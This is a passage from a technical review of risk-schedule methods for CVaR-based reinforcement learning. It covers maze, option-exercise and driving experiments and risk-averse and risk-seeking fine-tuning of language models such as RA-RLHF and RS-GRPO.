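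To see how much, suppose the long path takes eight more steps than the short one, as in a grid version of the maze that Mead and colleagues used, and keep the guard's odds as above. Over the worst fraction α′ of short-path episodes, the average payment is 6.4/α′ for any level of at least 0.2. It reaches 8 when α′ is 0.8, at about update 42. After that, for more than 80% of the run, the agent keeps to the short path even though the long path is better at every level.

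The reason is what the agent does by the time its objective changes. Let p be the probability that the policy still takes the long path at the fork. Once the worst episodes are all short-path episodes, the size of the update away from the short path is proportional to p. If p is close to zero, the agent makes the same choice in nearly all episodes and their returns differ only by luck, so the batch has almost no information about the alternative. With a fixed learning rate, an agent that starts the cautious phase at p = 0.001 needs about ten times as many updates to recover as one that starts at p = 0.01.

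Recovery is even harder in a real maze because the long path requires a series of unusual moves. If the agent makes only one of them and then returns to its usual route, it wastes steps and still meets the guard.

Any schedule that starts neutral carries this risk if the best neutral policy is very different from the best cautious one. Mead and colleagues give the same warning about annealing from a risk-neutral objective. Their own remedy caps the returns of high-return episodes instead of discarding them, but it has a related problem. When they set the initial cap high in the maze, which makes the objective closer to the ordinary average, the agent settled on the short path and didn't discover the long one.

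A warm start trains a risk-neutral policy first and then switches to CVaR. It has the same weakness, because it amounts to a schedule with one abrupt step.

Results from the lunar-landing simulator support the same conclusion. Landing on the right earned an extra 70 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 100, so a risk-neutral agent should land on the right and a risk-averse agent on the left. When Mead and colleagues mixed a trained risk-neutral policy with a risk-averse one that was still learning, the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy. Luo and Delage say that this mixing method works mainly when the best risk-neutral and risk-averse actions agree in most states.

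### Why the sampler may rescue the schedule

According to Greenberg and colleagues, the sampler preserves risk aversion while the schedule relaxes the objective. This is puzzling because, if the importance weights corrected perfectly for the harder conditions, the expected update at α′ = 1 would be the ordinary risk-neutral one. With a detour of eight steps, the short path would still have an advantage of 8 − 6.4 = 1.6 points, and the sampler would only reduce the noise.

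However, the weights can correct only for conditions that the sampler still draws. On the short path, the worst 5% of episodes all include the guard, so the sampler learns to make the guard present almost every time. Suppose that a fifth of each batch keeps the original conditions. Nearly all the guard-free episodes then come from that fifth, so their total weight is 0.16 instead of 0.8, while guarded episodes keep their correct total of 0.2. The weighted average payment rises from 6.4 to 6.4/0.36, or 17.8, which makes the long path better by almost 10 points even at α′ = 1.

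This calculation is only a possible explanation, but it would account for the results of all four variants. It would also mean that CeSoR's agent was never risk-neutral, even when its nominal level was 1, so its success would not be evidence that a neutral start is safe.

The 32-step limit may have helped too. Mead and colleagues observe that it makes the short path worse than wandering at the target risk level, so an agent that optimises CVaR is less likely to settle on the short path. Without the limit, an agent that never reaches the goal can lose up to 161 points, which makes even the short path attractive by comparison. The schedule-only agent kept to the short path despite the limit, so its failure is stronger evidence than it would be in the modified maze.

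Appendix H of the 2022 paper shows that an agent can get stuck even without discarding any episodes. In its comparison of distributional agents, described earlier, the agent that used CVaR both to learn and to choose actions did no better than one that never reaches the target. A distributional agent learns from both good and bad transitions, so blindness to success in the strict sense can't explain its failure.

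One possible cause is too little exploration. Another is that such agents usually apply CVaR again at every step, which Mead and colleagues say can make them too cautious or too optimistic. The appendix therefore gives little reason to expect that replacing the policy gradient with a distributional method would make a remedy unnecessary.

### Driving and server allocation

In the driving game, the agent follows another car and must stay close without hitting it. The other driver may speed up, change lanes or brake hard, and the sampler can make dangerous manoeuvres more common during training. The target level is 0.01, so only four episodes in a batch of 400 would count under the original conditions. The sampler therefore matters even apart from its effect on the schedule.

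CeSoR's average cost over the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than that of the standard methods. Greenberg and colleagues report that the CeSoR agent used the accelerator and brakes slightly less than a risk-neutral agent and kept slightly more distance, which was enough to prevent all accidents.

Starting risk-neutral is probably less of a problem in the driving game than in the maze. A driver can increase its following distance gradually, and each small increase reduces the risk of a crash, so a policy gradient can lead from the neutral policy to the cautious one. In the maze, the agent has to switch from the short path to the long one, and small changes to the short path don't lead there. The driving result is therefore weak evidence about whether a schedule can take an agent between very different strategies.

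In the server-allocation task, the agent decides how many servers to run as demand varies. Extra servers cost money, but too few cause delays when demand surges. The worst outcomes come from rare surges, so ordinary training contains few examples of them. Greenberg and colleagues report that CeSoR also improves risk aversion in this task. The task suits the method well because the simulator can generate surges as often as the sampler requires.

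### Convergence and control over the conditions

The convergence argument for CeSoR covers only training after the schedule ends. From update ρM onwards, the level stays at the target, and the agent follows an ordinary CVaR policy gradient with importance weights. Tamar and colleagues prove that the unweighted version converges to a local optimum under their assumptions. Their gradient estimate is biased because the threshold q is estimated from the same batch of episodes, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

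The proof doesn't establish which local optimum the agent will reach, and that optimum may not be the best policy. The outcome depends on the policy the agent has when the schedule ends, as the schedule-only agent in the maze shows. The proof also requires continuous returns, which excludes the tail barriers that motivated the schedule. Finally, it assumes unlimited training, but the agent in the example has 50 updates left.

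The schedule is a heuristic. No theorem gives its linear shape or the value of ρ, and the level falls at the same rate whether or not the agent has learned anything. A rule that waited until the failure rate was below the next level would address the returning barrier, but it would not bring back a strategy that the agent had stopped trying.

A more practical limitation of the sampler is that the designer must be able to change the training conditions. Mead and colleagues note that the method needs a description of each episode's conditions that captures some or all of the environment's randomness, and Luo and Delage say that it requires partial or full control over that randomness. A designer can make a guard appear or a car brake in a simulator, but can't choose how other people drive on real roads. The designer must also know how likely each condition originally was to compute the importance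 weights. If the sampler controls only some sources of randomness, bad luck from the others stays as rare in training as before. Without any such control, the designer would have to rely on the schedule alone, and the agent trained that way in the maze kept the risky path.

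## Training with and without a schedule in option exercise

In the maze, the schedule failed without the sampler. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, by Jeong and Hong, tests a schedule directly on option exercise, comparing the same algorithm trained with and without one in 24 settings, with ten runs each. The schedule raised the average CVaR in every setting. Most of the gain came from settings where some unscheduled runs learned to give up at the first opportunity, and it was small elsewhere.

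### When to exercise the option

A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, here 100. The option in this problem covers several assets, and the holder may buy whichever is worth most. The holder can exercise it once, on one of ten dates spaced four months apart over three years. Exercising at date t pays

$$R_t = e^{-0.05\,t/3}\,\max\left(0,\ \text{highest price} - 100\right)$$

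where t runs from 0 to 9 and the first factor discounts later payoffs by 5% a year.

The settings combine 20, 50, 100 or 200 assets with an initial price of 90, 100 or 110. In the twelve symmetric settings, every asset has a volatility of 20% a year. In the twelve asymmetric ones, volatility ranges from about 10% to 60%. Waiting usually earns more than exercising at once, because the highest price among many assets tends to rise. If 20 assets start at 110 with a volatility of 20%, the highest price after four months is typically about 133. Exercising at once pays 10 when the initial price is 110, and nothing when it is 90 or 100.

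The agent receives only one reward, so it has no earlier rewards to take into account. Jeong and Hong prove that the best policy for CVaR depends only on the current prices and the date. The agent's decision doesn't affect prices, so each simulated price path shows what exercising on each of the ten dates would have paid. The agent therefore always has data about waiting, so a failure to wait can't come from a lack of exploration.

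### The update and the schedule

The algorithm, DIOS (Distribution-Informed Optimal Stopping), trains a network that outputs a probability of stopping at each date. For each update, it simulates 20 price paths, samples a stopping date on each, and sets a threshold ν at the α-quantile of the 20 rewards. It then changes the network's parameters θ in the direction

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=0}^{9}\max(0,\ \nu - R_t)\,\nabla_\theta\psi_t$$

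averaged over the paths, where ψₜ is the probability of stopping at date t. A date that pays less than ν gets a penalty equal to the shortfall. Every date that pays at least ν gets no penalty, so the update treats a payoff just above the threshold the same as a very large one.

If the payoff on the sampled exercise date is above the threshold, the plain CVaR policy gradient does not use the path, but DIOS can still learn from poor payoffs on the path's other dates.

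Training lasts 6,000 updates. The risk level α stays at 1 for the first 1,500, falls linearly to 0.2 over the next 3,000 and stays there for the last 1,500. With 20 rewards per batch, the threshold starts at the highest reward and, as α falls, moves down one rank about every 188 updates. The first phase is nearly risk-neutral, although any payoff above the highest sampled reward counts only as much as that reward.

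### Results without the schedule

In the unscheduled runs, α was 0.2 from the first update. The table gives the average CVaR at α = 0.2 in the symmetric settings. A run counts as collapsed if its average stopping date is below 0.5. The risk-neutral agents used the same network but maximised the average payoff.

| Assets | Initial price | Scheduled | Unscheduled | Risk-neutral | Unscheduled runs that collapsed |
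|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 18.17 | 17.65 | 9.59 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 29.96 | 29.57 | 19.92 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 | 110 | 41.97 | 10.00 | 30.56 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 | 90 | 33.22 | 33.01 | 25.79 | 0 of 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 46.80 | 46.51 | 38.25 | 0 of 10 |
| 50 | 110 | 60.39 | 60.02 | 50.70 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 45.00 | 35.88 | 38.35 | 2 of 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 59.84 | 47.68 | 52.19 | 2 of 10 |
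| 100 | 110 | 74.67 | 61.51 | 66.03 | 2 of 10 |
| 200 | 90 | 57.14 | 45.66 | 50.88 | 2 of 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 73.26 | 58.55 | 66.12 | 2 of 10 |
| 200 | 110 | 89.38 | 73.47 | 81.36 | 2 of 10 |

With 20 assets and an initial price of 110, all ten runs without a schedule learned to exercise immediately for a payoff of 10. Risk-neutral agents did much better, even on the average of their worst fifth of outcomes (their CVaR). In seven of the twelve settings, risk-neutral training gave a higher average CVaR than training at the target level throughout.

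The asymmetric settings had the same number of collapses as the symmetric ones, in the corresponding settings. With 20 assets and an initial price of 110, the CVaR was 80.42 with the schedule, 10.00 without it and 48.86 for risk-neutral training. In the symmetric and asymmetric settings where no run collapsed, the schedule raised the CVaR by 0.2 to 1.1.

The schedule also did little for the runs that would have succeeded anyway. A run that always exercises the option immediately scores 0 or 10, depending on the initial price. If the two collapsed runs in each setting with 100 or 200 assets had exactly that score, the other eight runs without a schedule averaged within 0.3 of the scheduled runs in the symmetric settings and within about 1% in the asymmetric ones.

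The number of settings overstates the evidence on how often collapse happens. Jeong and Hong used the same ten random seeds throughout, so runs with the same seed and number of assets probably started with the same network. The six settings with 100 assets may therefore show the same two failures six times.

### Why the unscheduled runs stopped at once

The payoff formula suggests an explanation, although Jeong and Hong didn't test it. An untrained network of this type gives a stopping probability near one half, so about ten of the first 20 runs exercise at once. With an initial price of 110, those runs all earn exactly 10. At α = 0.2 the threshold is the fourth-lowest reward, which is at most 10 if at least four runs exercise at once. When the threshold is 10, the update treats a guaranteed 10 as no worse than a payoff of 60. Only payoffs below 10 count, and these occur only at later dates,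 so the update can only favour exercising at once.

With 20 assets, the payoff at the final date is below 10 on about one path in 400. Counting all dates, between 5% and 15% of batches contain such a payoff, so a full run has hundreds of updates that favour exercising immediately. With 50 assets, the final payoff is below 10 on only about one path in three million, so these updates almost never occur. Meanwhile, at a stopping probability of one half, about one batch in 775 has fewer than four immediate exercises, which raises the threshold above 10 and makes the update favour waiting. This fits the results of ten collapses with 20 assets and none with 50.

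At an initial price of 90 or 100, exercising immediately pays zero, the lowest possible payoff. When the threshold is also zero, the update is therefore zero, as with the tail barriers described earlier. A run may then stay near its starting point until a batch happens to produce a nonzero update. In testing, the agent exercises at the first date when its stopping probability is above one half. A network that starts slightly above one half and hardly changes would therefore exercise immediately and count as collapsed, which could explain some of the failures with 100 and 200 assets.

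A second problem in the paper fits this explanation. A seller receives nine offers one at a time and must accept one, with a cost for each offer seen. The offers vary continuously, so rewards don't concentrate at one value. Without a schedule, the plain CVaR policy gradient still came within 6% of DIOS in all 24 versions of this problem.

The schedule avoids the trap because its threshold starts at the highest reward in the batch, so the agent learns to wait while nearly every payoff still counts in training. It doesn't need the sampler that the maze required, probably because the risk-neutral and cautious policies are more alike here. Both wait, and they differ mainly in when they stop.

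### A rank of three instead of four

The scheduled and unscheduled runs also set the threshold differently. DIOS multiplies α by the batch size, rounds down and uses the reward at that rank, counting from the lowest, as the threshold. At α = 0.2 and a batch size of 20, the rank should be 4. Jeong and Hong report that the unscheduled runs used rank 4 but the scheduled runs used rank 3 in their final phase. They attribute this to floating-point arithmetic in the schedule but don't show the calculation.

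Judging from the formula, the schedule probably computes its final level as 1 + (0.2 − 1). Computers store most decimals as binary approximations, and in standard double precision this sum comes to 0.19999999999999996. Multiplying by 20 gives slightly less than 4, which rounds down to 3. The same calculation gives rank 1 for targets of 0.1 and 0.05, matching the ranks in the paper. Rank 1 is correct for 0.05, but the rank for 0.1 should be 2.

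Rank 3 of 20 corresponds to a risk level of 0.15, so the scheduled agents finished training at a more cautious effective level than their target, and the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the schedule. The difference in rank probably doesn't explain the collapses, though. An unscheduled run at rank 3 would need a batch with fewer than three immediate exercises to escape the trap, and such batches are about six times rarer than batches with fewer than four. Using rank 3 in both arms would probably have made the unscheduled runs collapse at least as often. It is less certain that the schedule caused the gains of 0.2 to 1.1 in the other settings, because a different rank could have caused changes of that size.

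The error halves the rank at a target of 0.1, so agents with that target finished training on the same threshold as agents with a target of 0.05. Without smoothing, DIOS beat both competing methods in only one of twelve settings. When Jeong and Hong smoothed the threshold across successive batches, DIOS beat them in all twelve. Smoothing makes the threshold less noisy but doesn't correct the rank.

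### What the convergence theorem covers

The paper's convergence theorem applies only to training at a fixed risk level. For K updates with batch size B and learning rate η, the average squared gradient of CVaR is at most

$$\frac{2D}{\eta K} + \frac{c}{B}$$

where D is the most that CVaR could improve from its starting value and c is a constant. More updates shrink the first term, but only larger batches shrink the second. The theorem also assumes that rewards are spread out around the threshold, which excludes a cluster of rewards at exactly 10. Jeong and Hong leave the analysis of a changing level open.

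### Other remedies at a fixed target level

The paper also compares DIOS with methods that keep the target level fixed throughout training. The table gives results for the symmetric settings.

| Method | Collapsed runs, out of 120 | CVaR with 20 assets, initial price 110 |
|---|---|---|
| DIOS with schedule | 0 | 41.97 |
| DIOS without schedule | 22 | 10.00 |
| Plain CVaR policy gradient | 13 | 32.22 |
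| Mixture policy | 16 | 25.79 |
| Return capping | 0 | 41.62 |
| Added quantile gradients | 0 | 41.89 |

The plain method collapsed less often than unscheduled DIOS. The plain method counts a payoff below 10 only if it stops on that date, whereas DIOS counts such payoffs on every date. This may make DIOS exercise immediately more often. The two methods also used different learning rates. Either way, part of what the schedule corrects may be a weakness of DIOS.

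Mead and colleagues' return capping method maximises the average of min(R, C), where R is the return and C is the cap. They prove that this gives the best CVaR policy if C is the α-quantile of that policy's returns. The worst fraction α of outcomes can then contribute at most α × (the best possible CVaR) to the capped average, and the rest can contribute at most (1 − α) × C. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy that maximises the capped average must also have the best CVaR.

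For continuous returns, the gradient of the capped average is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\min(R,C)] = F(C)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{F(C)}(R)$$

where F(C) is the share of episodes with returns at or below the cap. The update therefore points in the same direction as a CVaR update at risk level F(C). Most of a poor agent's returns lie below a well-chosen cap, so its effective level is close to 1. As the agent improves, fewer returns fall below the cap and the level drops towards the target. Return capping therefore behaves like a risk schedule that follows the agent's results instead of a timer, although Mead and colleagues don't describe it that way.

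The best policy's quantile is usually unknown, so after each update Mead and colleagues move the cap part of the way towards the current policy's α-quantile. If the cap equalled that quantile, the expected update would have the same direction as the plain one and would vanish in the same cases, so they also set a minimum cap. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it can't exceed the best policy's quantile. But with an initial price of 110, the CVaR of exercising at once is 10, and training can get stuck on that policy if the cap is also 10. They suggest a minimum slightly above the score of such a do-nothing policy.

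Jeong and Hong instead took the minimum cap from the results of their scheduled DIOS runs, so the 41.62 in the table depends indirectly on a schedule. When they took the cap from risk-neutral agents, the score fell to 37.92. That is far above 10, so return capping can avoid the collapse without a scheduled run, though with a lower CVaR.

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* has the agent act on a combination of a risk-neutral policy and an adjustable one. This changes the policy that the CVaR gradient adjusts, but not the form of the gradient. The risk-neutral part learns separately, using stored transitions that include those from episodes the CVaR gradient discards. If this part already does well in most states, the agent's worst episodes are less likely to be identical failures.

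In the option problem, the method collapsed slightly more often than the plain policy gradient. It failed in five of ten runs with 20 assets and an initial price of 110. The risk-neutral part had to learn during the same runs, so it may have helped little early on.

**Quantile gradients.** Luo and Delage maximise a weighted sum of two expressions for the same quantity:

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim U[0,\alpha]}\left[F^{-1}(\tau)\right]$$

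The two terms are equal by the definition of CVaR, so the weight ω only changes how the agent estimates the gradient. The first term uses the plain CVaR policy gradient. The second uses a critic, a separate network that learns the quantiles of the return from each state.

At the start of an episode, the agent draws a quantile level τ between 0 and α. After each reward, it resets τ to the level at which the remaining return would bring the episode to the same total as before. It then weights each action by τ if the outcome is at least as good as the critic's estimate, which makes the action more likely, and by τ − 1 if the outcome is worse. At τ = 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8.

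The two terms are the same function of the policy, so an exact gradient of the second term would also be zero in a flat tail. The benefit there must therefore come from approximation. It may come from the critic, which computes each quantile estimate by adding a positive amount to the previous one, so the estimated tail is never completely flat. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

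Jeong and Hong also tested the method after replacing the critic with the average reward of the previous batch. With 20 assets and an initial price of 110, CVaR fell from 41.89 to 33.08, close to the risk-neutral agents' 30.56. Results varied too little between runs for any run to have collapsed. Judging outcomes against the average reward was therefore enough to prevent collapse, but not to make the agent properly cautious. This variant also reduced ω during training, so the critic may not account for the whole difference.

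With its critic, the quantile method had no collapses in the main symmetric or asymmetric tests. Scheduled DIOS had a higher average CVaR in all 24 settings, but often by very little. With 200 symmetric assets and an initial price of 110, it scored 89.378 and the quantile method scored 89.375. Only five of the differences were significant at the 5% level, without any correction for multiple tests. The quantile method took four to five times as long to train, although the timings come from different sessions and some runs shared a processor. A schedule is therefore not the only way to avoid collapse, and its clearest advantage over the quantile method is faster training.

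Luo and Delage also compared these methods in a maze where the short path has a random reward with a standard deviation of 30. The target risk level was 0.1, and each method had ten runs. The plain policy gradient failed. Return capping earned high returns but did not always learn the safe path, even though it had the correct cap. The quantile method learned the safe path consistently. In their lunar-landing and pendulum tasks, they reduced ω to zero partway through training, so their method can also use a schedule, but for the gradient estimate rather than the risk level.

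A method can also adapt other parts of training while the risk level stays fixed. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) does this for an agent that reapplies CVaR at every step. The agent learns action values and a separate loss threshold for each state and action. A threshold that is too low causes a larger error in the action values, four times as large when the agent averages the worst fifth of losses. The controller therefore corrects the thresholds more strongly during the first 5% of training. For the first 60% of training, it picks the least-tried action in each state, and after that it mostly picks the action with the best estimated value. It also adjusts the step sizes and averages more estimates as training proceeds.

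In 20 runs of a Bitcoin trading task, the controller cut the average inconsistency between the learned values and their learning targets by about 85%. Wu and colleagues did not change the CVaR estimator or the values that training should converge to, so the improvement shows that the agent solved the same problem more accurately.

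## Risk schedules in the fine-tuning of language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues applied the soft-risk schedule of Greenberg and colleagues to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), so that the models would produce toxic and negative text less often. Researchers who train models on mathematics mostly want risk-seeking training instead, because a rare correct solution helps them more than a bad attempt hurts. Some of them also change the strength of that preference during training.

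### What a bad tail means for a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When reinforcement learning is used to fine-tune it, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a complete response to a prompt is an episode. A reward model, often trained on human preferences, scores the finished response, and the method is then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most versions subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the return for response y to prompt x is

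$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Returns vary because prompts differ and because the model samples its tokens at random. The bad tail can mean the worst episodes across all prompts or the worst responses to each prompt, and these can be very different. Suppose one prompt in five is hostile, and every response to a hostile prompt scores below every response to the others. At α = 0.2, CVaR over all episodes is the average return of all responses to hostile prompts, good or bad. Raising this average makes the model better at hostile prompts, but the objective is risk-neutral about the randomness of sampling. A separate CVaR for each prompt would instead average the worst fifth of the responses to that prompt.

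*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tail separately for each prompt and attributes the same objective to Chaudhary's method. But the algorithm Chaudhary and colleagues describe ranks the whole batch together, so it selects hard prompts as well as bad responses.

### A shrinking share of the batch

The RA-RLHF algorithm starts from a model already trained to imitate positive or non-toxic text. In each iteration, the model responds to a batch of 128 prompts. The algorithm updates the model on the whole batch for the first 30 iterations, and then only on the episodes with the lowest returns. The share of episodes it keeps falls linearly, as in CeSoR, and reaches the target level α after 95% of the M iterations.

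The good starting model and the 30 full batches are both meant to prevent blindness to success. The table gives the number of episodes kept in two of the tasks.

| Iteration | Movie reviews (α = 0.4, M = 194) | Wikipedia comments (α = 0.2, M = 288) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 128 | 128 |
| 100 | 94 | 99 |
| 150 | 69 | 78 |
| Target reached | 52, at iteration 185 | 26, at iteration 274 |

The model trains at its target risk level for only about 10 or 15 iterations. The level averages 0.73 over the whole run for the reviews and 0.62 for the comments, so most of the training is only mildly risk-averse.

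RA-RLHF's update also differs from the CVaR policy gradient, which never gives an episode in the tail a positive weight. RA-RLHF runs PPO on the episodes it keeps. PPO compares each one with a critic's estimate of the expected return, so a response that beats the estimate becomes more likely even if it is in the worst fifth of the batch. In practice this is close to ordinary RLHF on the prompts the model handles worst. It may also reduce the danger of blindness to success, because the model can still learn from the better responses in the tail.

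### Tail and average scores

In the first task, the model continues a movie review so that a sentiment classifier rates it positive. In the other two tasks, the model continues Wikipedia comments or web text (the RealToxicityPrompts data set), and a toxicity classifier scores the result. Most experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and one used GPT-J with 6 billion.

The "tail" in these results is the set of prompts that themselves score worst, such as review openings that score −2.5 or below. The tail score is the average score of the responses to those prompts, so it doesn't measure how bad the worst responses are. Higher scores are better throughout.

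| Task and model | Tail, RLHF | Tail, RA-RLHF | Average, RLHF | Average, RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 | | |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | | |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |

The figures with spreads come from three training runs, and the rest come from one. The tail gains on the two toxicity tasks are much larger than the noise, while the larger gain on reviews is less certain. The GPT-J run hit a time limit after 70% of the training data. If its schedule was planned for all the data, the risk level had fallen only to about 0.56 by then.

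The average scores rose too, although ordinary RLHF is designed to maximise the average. RA-RLHF may have done better because it stops updating on prompts that already go well, or because it moved further from the reference model. RLHF maximises the score minus a penalty for this distance, so a model with a larger penalty can also have a higher score. RA-RLHF adjusts the size of the penalty using only the episodes it keeps, and its models were slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to more aggressive changes. Comparing the two methods at equal distance from the reference model would distinguish between these explanations.

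None of the experiments separates the effect of the schedule from that of the risk-averse objective. The ablation on movie reviews varies the target risk level α and the number of full-batch iterations, but the risk level falls gradually in every run. Cutting the full-batch phase from 30 iterations to 1 raised the reward from 1.57 to 1.62, and lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised it to 1.76. The experiments don't include a run with the risk level fixed at 0.4 from the first iteration, which would have tested the schedule.

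Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a schedule may be unnecessary here. They write CVaR as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\eta-R)\right]\right\}$$

and train a second network to predict the best threshold η for each prompt. In one comparison they trained separate models this way, each at a single risk level from start to finish. These models beat RA-RLHF at the same levels in most cases. The two methods compute their updates differently, so the result doesn't show that RA-RLHF would do as well without its schedule. It does show that a language model can learn a cautious objective from the first update without collapsing.

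Their tests of RA-RLHF also suggest that whether more cautious training lowers scores at less cautious levels depends on the task. They trained 70-million-parameter models at one risk level and measured their CVaR at others. On movie reviews, training at the more cautious α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the CVaR at 0.2 from 0.29 to 0.66 and lowered the CVaR at 0.8 from 0.89 to 0.79, though the spread between runs was about 0.25. On a task about harmful answers, the more cautious model scored higher at both levels, with 8.48 against 5.57 at 0.2 and 9.14 against 8.74 at 0.8.

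### Risk-seeking for rare correct solutions

In training on mathematics problems, a checker gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and weights each response by its reward minus the group's average. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, argue that GRPO concentrates the model on solutions it already favours. Several of the models they trained with GRPO had a lower pass@k than the original model once k exceeded 256.

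Their method, RS-GRPO, replaces the average reward for each prompt with the entropic risk measure that Liang and Luo used, with a positive β to make the model risk-seeking. The measure equals the average at β = 0 and approaches the highest reward the model can get as β grows. The weight on response i in a group of N becomes

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}-1\right)$$

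Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the parameter β in RS-GRPO changes how much each problem counts but not the relative weights of the responses to it. For example, suppose one response in 16 is correct. GRPO gives it a weight of 0.94, and RS-GRPO with β = 2 gives it 2.14, which is 2.28 times as large. The weights on the incorrect responses grow by the same factor. If 15 of the 16 are correct, every weight shrinks to 0.46 of its GRPO value. At β = 2, problems that the model solves less than about 34% of the time count for more than they do in GRPO.

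Despite their opposite names, RS-GRPO and RA-RLHF both shift training towards prompts that the model handles badly. When the model has a rare success on such a prompt, RS-GRPO gives it extra weight, while RA-RLHF discards it if its score is too high for the low-scoring tail.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a choice among 100 actions. The policy starts out concentrated on an action with a reward of 0.6, while the best action has a reward of 1. With β below 4, the policy's reward stayed near 0.6, and with β at 4 or more, it found the best action. They prove that an exact update makes the best action more likely when β is at least log(1/p)/Δ, where p is that action's current probability and Δ is the difference between its reward and the next best. When Δ is 0.4, this threshold is 11.5 for a p of 1% and 1.7 for a p of 50%. Beyond a certain point, a larger β slows learning. The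 theory gives some support to a schedule in which β starts high and falls as the model improves.

In practice, sampling limits what risk-seeking training can do. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses has about a 15% chance of containing a correct one. When all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero for any β, so risk-seeking can amplify a rare success only after the model has sampled one.

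The main experiments used β = 2. The table lists percentages averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@32 after it.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

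On two other models, RS-GRPO beat GRPO but not the original model at high values of k. RS-GRPO was also slightly less reliable on easy problems. Of the problems tested on the 7B model, 8% went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, and 3% went from always solved to usually solved.

### Changing the parameter during training

All the results Jiang and colleagues report use a fixed β. In an appendix, they say they also tried lowering β gradually, switching from a large β to the ordinary average, and giving harder prompts a larger β. None of these had a higher pass@1 than a fixed β of 2. Jiang and colleagues give no figures for these comparisons and don't mention pass@32, so this is a weak negative result, but it directly tests schedules against a well-chosen constant.

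Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, had more success with a different parameter. They optimise pass@k, the expected best reward in k attempts. This is the power distortion described earlier with η = k − 1, so k = 1 is risk-neutral and a larger k is more risk-seeking. On the MATH benchmark, training with k fixed at 8 instead of 1 raised Gemma 2 9B's pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered its pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. When they trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1, pass@k rose with no loss of pass@1.

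The gradient explains why the switch could help. If the model solves a problem with probability p, then

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

At k = 8, pass@k training multiplies a problem's gradient by 5.6 if the model solves it 5% of the time and by 0.06 if the model solves it half the time, so training nearly ignores half-solved problems. Returning to k = 1 restores their weight. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a second reason to return to k = 1, proving that under some conditions an update that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. This can happen when improving on hard prompts makes the model worse on easy ones. RS-GRPO at β = 2 reduces the weight of easy problems much less, and its pass@1 held up without a schedule, which may be why Jiang's group gained nothing from one.

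The evidence for Walder and Karkhanis's method is mixed. When Jiang and colleagues ran it with a fixed k of 4, it did worse than GRPO on pass@1 and pass@32. They attribute this to its weights, which are never negative and so never directly discourage a wrong answer.

A change in k can also act like a change in the learning rate. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that larger values of k slowed learning on maze problems because they made the weights smaller, and that a higher learning rate largely fixed this. A schedule that lowers k may therefore help partly by making the updates larger.

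Yu and colleagues controlled for the size of the weights, but their β changes within each response instead of over training. They work with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked block of text and reveal several tokens at a time. β is highest when the block is fully masked and falls towards half that value as tokens appear. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, pass@1 on AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 3.9% with GRPO to 9.6%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the falling β beat a constant one in 26 of 28 comparisons, and the gains persisted when the overall size of the weights matched GRPO's. However, the 28 comparisons reuse the same responses at seven values of k, and Yu and colleagues chose both the schedules and the checkpoints using the benchmark results.

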